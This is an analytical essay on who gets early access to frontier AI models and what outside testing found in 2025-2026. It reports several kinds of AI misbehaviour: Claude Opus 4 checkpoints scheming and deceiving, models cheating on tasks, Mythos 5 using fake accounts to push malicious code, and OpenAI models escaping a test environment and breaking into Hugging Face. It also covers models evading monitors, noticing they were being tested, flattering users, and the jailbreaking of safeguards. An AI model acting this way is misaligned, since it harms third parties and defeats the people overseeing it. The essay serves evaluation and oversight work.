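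On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two conditions for joining. An attack on the organisation's code had to be potentially catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, though the announcement didn't list them. Anthropic had consulted the US government about the expansion, but it appeared to have chosen the partners itself.

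### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI had a similar group called Daybreak for its own cybersecurity model. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reports that both companies decided who got in and often included major enterprise customers. It doesn't explain how OpenAI chose Daybreak's members.

This makes the two programmes hard to compare. Anthropic's test of potential harm was vague, and Anthropic alone decided who met it. But a water company that Anthropic turned down could argue that its software served enough people. It couldn't make the same argument to OpenAI without knowing what OpenAI was looking for.

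### Repairing software and examining the model

People often confuse two reasons for giving outsiders early access to a dangerous model. One is to let them find and fix flaws in their own software. The other is to let them examine what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. These jobs need different people. An engineer at a power company may know its control software extremely well but not know how to tell whether a model is underperforming on purpose.

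Anthropic chose Glasswing's members to look for flaws in their code, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure their devices and carry out practice attacks on their own systems. It didn't ask them to check its claims about the model or look for dangers outside cybersecurity. In June, it named "safety testers" among the groups it wanted to add later, which suggests they had not been a priority until then.

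UK AISI and other outside groups separately tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed two US agencies, CISA and CAISI, on the model's abilities before the launch. Readers can learn very little about the extent of the outside testing from Glasswing's long list of members.

Members learned some things about the model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. It also noted that other models had found many of the same bugs, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Lets Claude Mythos Spread Its Glasswings*. That comparison is unflattering to the model, so members apparently had some freedom to criticize it. But outsiders can't repeat Cloudflare's test because its code is private.

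Not all use of Mythos was defensive, either. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA use the model in cyber operations against adversaries.

### What the head start achieved

The safety case is that the flaws already existed, and withholding Mythos Preview from everyone would have left them in place until somebody else built a similar model. A general release would have started a race between attackers and the people writing repairs. Giving the model to the companies that make the most common software lets them repair the flaws first, and a repair to a browser or operating system protects everyone who installs it, whether or not they have access to the model.

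Alex Stamos, who once led security at Facebook, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Stamos thought that in about six months, freely downloadable models would match the best closed ones at finding bugs, and every ransomware gang could then use them. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic and said this was one reason he sought outside opinions.

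The head start over other developers was short, so defenders had to use it quickly. On 26 June, 80 days after Glasswing began, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described the model as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, while writing only about a third as much text.

According to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), its partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser. But the report doesn't include a total for how many of the 10,000 flaws were repaired.

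Anthropic did publish detailed figures for a separate project, in which it scanned more than 1,000 open-source programs itself.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Flaws among those checked that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
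| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| High or critical flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The last two rows aren't strictly subsets of the rows above, because Anthropic sent some reports unchecked at maintainers' request. Still, maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws of all severities had been patched, or 6%.

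Anthropic explained the low number by saying that maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that many of the reports were recent, and that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. But it conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks. If that average covers only bugs that maintainers had already patched, it is too low because it leaves out the ones that are taking longer.

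So the model found flaws much faster than volunteers could repair them. Repairing 75 flaws in common software still supports the safety case, and large companies could probably repair their own code faster than volunteers could. But the backlog suggests that open-source maintainers needed more paid help. Anthropic's donations to open-source groups were 4% of the amount it set aside in credits.

### The marketing case

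Anthropic sells to large firms, so being associated with these partners was good for its business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Amazon is also a major backer. Partners who built their security work around Mythos Preview during the free period would have a reason to pay for it when their credits ran out. Anthropic also released Claude Security, a tool that scans enterprise customers' code with its public models, and offered some customers the tools it had developed with Glasswing's partners. The programme led to a product so soon that it probably had some commercial purpose.

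A model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell also gets far more coverage than one that is 10% better at writing code, and readers who can't try it have to rely on the developer's examples. Gizmodo said the slow rollout felt more like a "marketing gimmick" than a real precaution, and noted that the June expansion came just as Anthropic announced plans to sell shares to the public. The planned sale gave the company good reason to look both powerful and responsible.

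In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie accepted that holding the model back showed seriousness, but objected to how little Anthropic had revealed. They compared the announcement to a highlight reel. Security contractors had broadly agreed with the model's severity ratings in 198 cases. But Anthropic hadn't published how often the model flagged sound code before its output was filtered, and other researchers had found that similar models could catch nearly every real bug while also reporting plausible ones that didn't exist. Sorting through thousands of false alarms would take a large team of experts.

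The May figures are a partial answer to this. About 9% of the supposedly serious flaws that people checked weren't real, which is a respectable rate. But people had checked only 28% of the total, and Anthropic didn't explain how it chose which to check first.

In June, Schneier (2026) was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the programme "a fantastic PR move", finding the low number of patches suspicious and complaining that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but that reason did not justify withholding totals, such as how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed.

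Outsiders could check a few of Anthropic's claims. Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners, traced the OpenBSD repair through public records and found a three-week-old check among lines of code about 27 years old. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was justified this time. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, which acts as a digital fingerprint of the details. Once Anthropic reveals those details, anyone can confirm that it had them in April. This can prove that the flaws were real, but not how many false alarms came with them.

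### Aisle's test with small models

The most damaging evidence against Anthropic's claims came from the security company Aisle, which tested several small open models and found the same flaws that Anthropic had showcased, according to Gizmodo. Schneier makes the slightly weaker claim that Aisle replicated "many" of the published examples. If a small model that anyone can download finds the same flaws, it is harder to see why Anthropic had to restrict access to Mythos Preview.

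Aisle ran its test after Anthropic published the examples, so it knew which programs contained flaws. Neither Gizmodo nor Schneier describes how much code Aisle gave the models, or how often the models flagged sound code. An invented example shows why both details matter.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or small blocks of code, and one contains a serious flaw. A small model spots 90% of flawed functions but also flags 10% of sound ones. If a tester shows it only the flawed function, it will probably find the flaw and look as good as Mythos Preview. If it has to search the whole program, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms. An engineer who spent an hour checking each one would need about 25 weeks. A model that flags only 0.1% of sound functions would raise about ten false alarms, which would take little more than a day to check.

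Aisle's result, as Schneier and Gizmodo describe it, also doesn't address whether a model can exploit the flaws it finds. In an Anthropic experiment, the company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred tries, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. These are Anthropic's own figures, but UK AISI also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks.

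The test therefore shows that small models can recognise some of the showcased flaws, and that the examples alone were poor evidence of a breakthrough. It doesn't show that small models could have found the flaws unaided or used them in an attack. In June, Schneier wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. That went too far, because nobody outside had the data to settle the question.

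Aisle's result weakens the argument for keeping this particular model scarce, but it is also awkward for people who think the danger was hype. If small public models can find these flaws, attackers can too, and defenders need to hurry even more.

### The case for funded academic access

Schneier and Lie argued that language models work best on software similar to the code they were trained on, such as big browsers and Linux, whose makers were already in Glasswing. Models are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing expertise, while defenders in the same field had no access to the model.

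They proposed independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. They wrote that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community.

Anthropic's June expansion met part of this by adding companies that supply hospitals and utilities, but a supplier has less reason than a university to publish bad news about its products or the model. Researchers would also be better placed to run the comparison that Aisle's test left undone, by having every model search the same code and counting the false alarms.

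Including research teams would cost little. One per cent of Glasswing's credits is $1 million, enough to give 20 teams $50,000 each. Anthropic's ordinary research grants in 2024 were $1,000. Security is a better objection, since a university team might share its access too freely or have it stolen. But Anthropic already had security requirements for companies and could have asked university teams to meet them too.

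### The export controls of 12 June

For a while in June, Anthropic lost control over who could use its new model. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version with strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. They cited a national security concern without defining it, although the Commerce Department's tests of Fable had found nothing significant.

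The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing launch partner, had got past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Aisle made a similar argument about Mythos, but it is stronger here because Anthropic only had to show that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Aisle's argument depends on its result reflecting how well a model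 searches for flaws unaided.

Stamos, who had supported Glasswing, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government may have known something it didn't publish. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

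The order affected Glasswing's members and other users very unevenly:

| Who | What happened to their access |
|---|---|
| The public | Lost Fable 5 on 12 June and got it back on 1 July |
| Cisco and Dragos, two US security suppliers | Kept the older Mythos Preview |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Lost its invitation to Glasswing within days; later got Mythos 5, after Mythos 5.1 was out |
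| Parts of the NSA | Lost Mythos 5, though they may have kept earlier versions |
| About 100 US organisations | Got Mythos 5 back from 26 June |
| Glasswing partners abroad | Still waiting for Mythos 5 on 30 June |

The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that it wasn't clear how Anthropic decided who kept the preview. The order didn't cover the preview, so it can't fully explain why ENISA lost access while Cisco kept it. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) describes an even stranger case, in which the government took a security tool away from its own experts.

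Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, also came back first. That order makes more sense if the aim was to keep the model from foreigners than if the worry was a hole in Fable's safeguards, because a short list of American organisations is easier to check than the general public.

The episode complicates the argument that Anthropic's warnings were partly advertising, because they helped persuade the government to take the company's best product off the market for almost three weeks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

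### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners instead, at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the partners' "participation has been shared with the government". The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners, none of whom OpenAI had named.

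OpenAI complied but objected, writing that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept good tools from defenders and others. It hoped to learn from the preview whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. Twenty approved customers could help answer the second question, but they could tell OpenAI little about the first because they had no reason to attack the model. OpenAI relied on separate red teams to do that.

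The preview lasted 12 days. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Twelve days gave 20 companies very little time to repair their software, and OpenAI did not present the preview as a repair programme. The preview served mainly to reassure the government. OpenAI got little marketing benefit from it, since it couldn't sell the model widely and didn't publish the customers' names.

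### The trusted-partner list

In mid-July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for the government and companies to find and fix software flaws. A person familiar with the plan told CNBC that it would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The story also included a report that future rollouts would need explicit government approval for each partner, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt.

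The White House denied approving releases. An official told CNBC that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. That is hard to reconcile with Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which reports that in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

Under June's executive order, developers and the government choose trusted partners together, but the framework for choosing them is unpublished. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted it was unclear who the partners would be. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America.

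Critics from opposite political camps objected to the secrecy of the process. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) said that outsiders could not verify any part of it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress warned that an administration could secretly give one political party's committee early access before an election and refuse the other's. This was a hypothetical, and there is no evidence that it has happened, but outsiders could not rule it out without published criteria or names.

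A secret government list is harder to challenge than Glasswing's, because Anthropic named its launch partners and gave a reason for choosing them. But the government doesn't sell the models and has no need to flatter large customers. It still has favourites, and companies that want a place on the list have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Neither kind of list does much for people who examine models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help find problems such as jailbreaks. A list built around companies with software to protect could easily leave those evaluators out.

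### Applying for access since October

Anthropic has since replaced invitations with applications. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals access to advanced capabilities and blocks fewer of their requests. The programme has three tiers, and Glasswing's members move into one called Specialized Access. Life scientists can apply through a separate programme.

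These programmes now cover Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the price of Mythos Preview. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

The public can use the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards. Vetted users now get looser limits on dangerous work instead of exclusive access to a model. Looser limits are easier to justify on safety grounds and much less useful as publicity. Outsiders can test most of the model's abilities instead of taking them on trust, but not the cybersecurity and biology skills that the safeguards block.

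In its description of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tells applicants to go through its own programmes and doesn't mention government approval for individual users. The White House may have stopped checking users' names, or it may still be checking them in private. A security team that receives a rejection from Anthropic in December 2026 may not be able to tell whether Anthropic or the White House made the decision.

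## What has outside testing found, and has it changed a release?

Outside testing succeeds most clearly when a tester finds a fault the developer had missed and reports it before launch, and the developer then fixes it or delays or cancels the release. If the developer already knew about the fault, it might have fixed it anyway. A report that arrives after launch can still help, but by then the public has the faulty model.

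By this standard, outside testers had some successes in 2025 and 2026, which led to fixes. There is no well-documented case of a company cancelling or delaying a public release because of an outside evaluator's findings.

### Weak safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and a virtual computer for its user. CAISI got early access that month and used it to learn how the system worked, but did its red teaming on the released version. It found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick on the model could take over a user's session about half the time. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

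CAISI found previously unknown flaws and OpenAI fixed them in a day, but the product was already public. OpenAI could have fixed them before launch without much delay if CAISI had been able to attack the finished system a week earlier.

UK AISI started sooner, and from May 2025 it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and later GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unusually deep access, with prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the reasoning of the monitor that checks conversations. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded to some of them by changing the product, how it enforced its policies or how it trained its filters. The work continued across launches, so UK AISI could then attack the new version. OpenAI didn't say which weaknesses it had fixed before each launch, so outsiders can't count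 them.

Anthropic published a similar account the same month. The two institutes had attacked successive versions of the filters that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and one of their attacks led Anthropic to redesign the system rather than patch it.

In the clearest case from 2026, UK AISI found a weakness in GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards before release, which led OpenAI to change them. This case meets every part of the standard, except that only OpenAI checked the fix, and its own testing had presumably missed the original weakness.

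### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research gave the most severe public warning so far after testing an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4. It found that the model schemed and deceived people more than any other it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to release that version publicly or internally. Apollo thought the model's attempts at subversion would probably have failed in practice, and the test situations were contrived. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and printed Apollo's advice in the system card.

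Anthropic replied that it had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests of early checkpoints. It attributed the behaviour to the model being too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, partly because Anthropic had accidentally left a dataset out of training. Anthropic said it had since reduced the problem and was confident that the final model was about as deceptive as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models already on the market.

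Before launch, Apollo gave its warning and Anthropic changed the model, but Anthropic would probably have changed it without Apollo. The public gained more than Anthropic did, because companies rarely publish advice against their own products, and readers learned how badly a nearly finished model could behave after one mistake in training.

The system card contains no Apollo assessment of the final version. A developer can answer almost any warning about an early checkpoint by saying it has fixed the problem. Anthropic's explanation was plausible and specific, but the obvious way to check it would have been to rerun Apollo's tests, which had produced the alarming result.

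### The review of OpenAI's worst-case tests for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. A company can't recall such a model, and anyone with the skill can train its refusals away. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, tested it, and concluded that it didn't reach the "High" level in the company's risk policy.

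Few outsiders could afford to repeat these experiments. Instead, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. OpenAI says that over several weeks it shared the results of individual test runs and details of the fine-tuning with them, and collected their recommendations in a structured form.

The model card gives the counts. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

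| Recommendations | Made | Adopted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as high urgency | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Others | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | 11 | 11 |

OpenAI adopted 75% of the urgent recommendations and 20% of the others, so it seems to have taken the reviewers' priorities seriously. Some changes were substantial, such as replacing an outdated virology test and adding training data on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, which made the fine-tuned model a more realistic worst case. Others only made the paper clearer. OpenAI also explained why it refused the other three urgent recommendations.

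This was an unusual success because the reviewers found faults in the test rather than in the model. Finding them before an irreversible release is valuable, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. But OpenAI still ran the experiments, and its conclusion stayed the same. The review's best feature may be the count, because most system cards mention outside advice without revealing how much of it the company ignored.

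### Findings that a developer can live with

Many outside findings are too mild to stop a launch, or too hard to interpret. Before GPT-5 came out, METR used AI to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and that it had cheated on its tasks many times. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about how it had trained and tested the model, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

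OpenAI released GPT-5, and in 2026 it released GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had caught cheating more often than any other public model. Both decisions may have been reasonable. Cheating on programming tasks is annoying and sometimes harmful, but METR was looking mainly for signs of catastrophic risk. OpenAI and the public learned something about the models from the tests, but the results didn't give OpenAI a strong reason to delay either release.

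During a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. Newer models did better, but the two organizations disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had detected that they were in a test.

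That disagreement affects how far any clean result can be trusted. The earlier finding may have led to a real repair if better training explains the improvement, but the fault may still be there if the newer models recognised the test. METR (2026) similarly objected, in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, that awareness of being tested could have weakened some of the reassuring results.

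### The over-flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something rash. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and published a candid account of the mistake on 2 May.

OpenAI's formal tests of the update had looked good, and the small share of users who tried it in an experiment had appeared to like it. But some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

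These expert testers seem to have been mostly OpenAI's own staff, whose informal trials the company calls "vibe checks", so the case is weak evidence about outside testers. But it is strong evidence that a warning counts for little without numbers to support it, and an outsider's vague unease would probably have counted for even less.

OpenAI also overestimated the evidence against the testers' concerns. Its user experiment measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery, so the good result was what it should have seen if the testers were right. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery, so those scores didn't contradict the testers either. A week's delay would also have done little harm, because users already had an earlier version of GPT-4o.

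Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to let some users volunteer for early trials and to add tests for flattery. These changes address the mistake, but applying them when a model has good scores and a fixed launch date is harder than promising them right after an embarrassing week.

### Faults that outsiders found after launch

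xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users had noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a divisive subject, the model sometimes searched for what Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had posted about it. Willison was among those who reproduced this. xAI changed the model's instructions the following week.

xAI reported that outside evaluators had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks. Either they missed a fault that anyone could find by asking a simple question, or they weren't looking for it, or they found it and xAI released the model anyway. The most likely explanation is that the company had hired them to look for dangerous abilities. A long test with a narrow purpose can easily miss an obvious problem outside that purpose.

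Amazon's researchers found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the model being withdrawn from the market for almost three weeks. No known pre-release report has had as large an effect. But the US government forced the withdrawal, and the model was already public.

A popular model may have more conversations in its first hour than all its testers had in a month, so faults found soon after launch don't prove that the earlier testing was bad. A common, easily recognised fault, like Grok 4's, is more worrying because a few dozen varied early users would probably have seen it.

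| Case | New to the developer? | Found before launch? | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Yes | No | Fixed the flaws within one business day |
| UK AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Apparently | Unclear for each weakness | Made repairs, which UK AISI could attack again |
| Apollo on Claude Opus 4 | Mostly not | Yes | Reduced the problem and released the model |
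| Reviewers of the gpt-oss tests | Yes, for some gaps in the method | Yes | Adopted 11 of 22 recommendations |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5 | Apparently | Yes | Changed the safeguards, without a successful outside check |
| Users on Grok 4 | Unclear | No | Changed the model's instructions |

### Incidents inside the companies

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened before any public launch, while companies were testing models on their own systems. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and a Meta model did something similar.

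An evaluator who sends prompts to a model from outside can learn that the model is good at hacking, but not that the company has connected its test machines to the internet by mistake or that nobody is watching them. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal activity. But according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the tests in which the Hugging Face incident began. The overall figure may have been accurate and still left out some of the activity that most needed watching.

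Anthropic initially missed one of its own cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across that set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, or 2%, for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

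METR hadn't read the missing transcripts when Anthropic found the incident. Having to prepare evidence for an outsider was enough to expose a gap in the company's own search. This benefit is easy to overlook because METR could not list the incident among its findings.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. Outside evaluators tested that model shortly before launch, but they could not have known about the break-in, because Anthropic didn't know either. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had given the models internet access, so outside testers can create risks as well as find them.

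*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes another, longer gap. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its filters had not worked properly for eleven months without anyone at the company noticing, and this affected its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

These incidents did slow development. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 18 August it would reduce its pace while it overhauled its research and training systems, and that the same week it delayed a model release, citing a safety review. No outside evaluator appears to have prompted the delay. A real break-in at another company seems to have persuaded OpenAI to slow down, which years of test reports had not done.

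### What METR learned from withheld evidence

In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers February to July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR staff read the internal version, which contains material that Anthropic kept out of the public one.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the withheld material,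 they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Both organisations call the risk "low", but the reason it is low matters a great deal for the next release. If good safeguards keep it low, a somewhat stronger model may be safe too, but if it is low because the models are limited, that conclusion could stop being true with the next model. A reader of the public report would have had less reason to worry about this.

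METR says it had only Anthropic's document to work from, and it calls its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments without altering its conclusions.

The public and private versions can be compared more exactly on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording is literally true of 1.97, but most readers would imagine a lower number.

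METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on this and other private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July had been low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public still has to take much of this on trust. In a companion report on the pace of Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps. But outside experts who disagree with METR can't use the same evidence to challenge its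 conclusions.

METR can also disagree with a company's reasoning while accepting its conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought the report hadn't shown this. Without other evidence, METR said, it would probably have disagreed. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

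That is a new fault followed by an expected correction, but it came three months after Anthropic released the model. None of these reviews could have changed the releases they covered, though they may affect later ones if Anthropic improves its surveys and monitoring before the next model is ready.

### Assessors inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with about the same access as employees who do similar work. The proposal starts with the risks from a company's own use of AI.

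| Area | What assessors would examine | A related failure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents | Live monitors, rules for which activity they cover, flagged transcripts, how fast a person reviews them | OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in |
| Security controls and permissions | Test environments, internet restrictions, the passwords and computing power that agents can use | Misconfigured test environments at Anthropic and Meta |
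| Alignment of the models | Behaviour throughout training, and whether training methods will work on stronger models | An error at Anthropic let a model's private reasoning affect its rewards in 8% of training episodes |

Assessors could also interview staff, attend meetings and read incident reports. They would work continuously where possible and publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

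Two short trials suggest that outside testing works. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found ways Anthropic hadn't known about for an agent's activity to escape it. METR called one of them very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident, four more than they had planned.

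The OpenAI investigation also shows how difficult and expensive outside testing can be. The assessors had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The model use cost about $400,000. The assessors estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and they could not question the model involved.

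Longer stays inside a company need more assessors. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that level, continuous assessment of the six companies that signed the White House accord would need about 15 full-time assessors. That number is small, but few organisations can do this work, and each assessor inside a company is one fewer testing models before release. METR seems willing to accept this, since its June progress report (METR, 2026) found periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than tests of a single model at its release.

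Embedding assessors in a company has mixed effects on security. Assessors on the premises can use the company's own computers, so the company doesn't have to give them sensitive access over the internet, where attackers might steal it. But they will also overhear conversations and see projects that have nothing to do with the assessment. Companies can supervise assessors, screen what they take away and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. Some senior US bank examiners face a one-year bar of this kind.

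An assessor's findings could also end up in a lawsuit. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While embedding remains voluntary, companies that allow it take on risks that secretive companies avoid. The proposal mentions letting companies withdraw before publication, which would encourage them to take part but would also let them withdraw when publication mattered most.

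The strongest objections concern independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it has no authority Anthropic can't take back, and its people are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

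Gyges is right that METR can't act as a bank supervisor does. A supervisor has legal authority, while Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. But METR can still find problems. It found holes in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks with one person, and its published reviews have been fairly harsh. Embedding METR is a poor substitute for regulation, but it is much better than giving outside testers a week to prompt a model.

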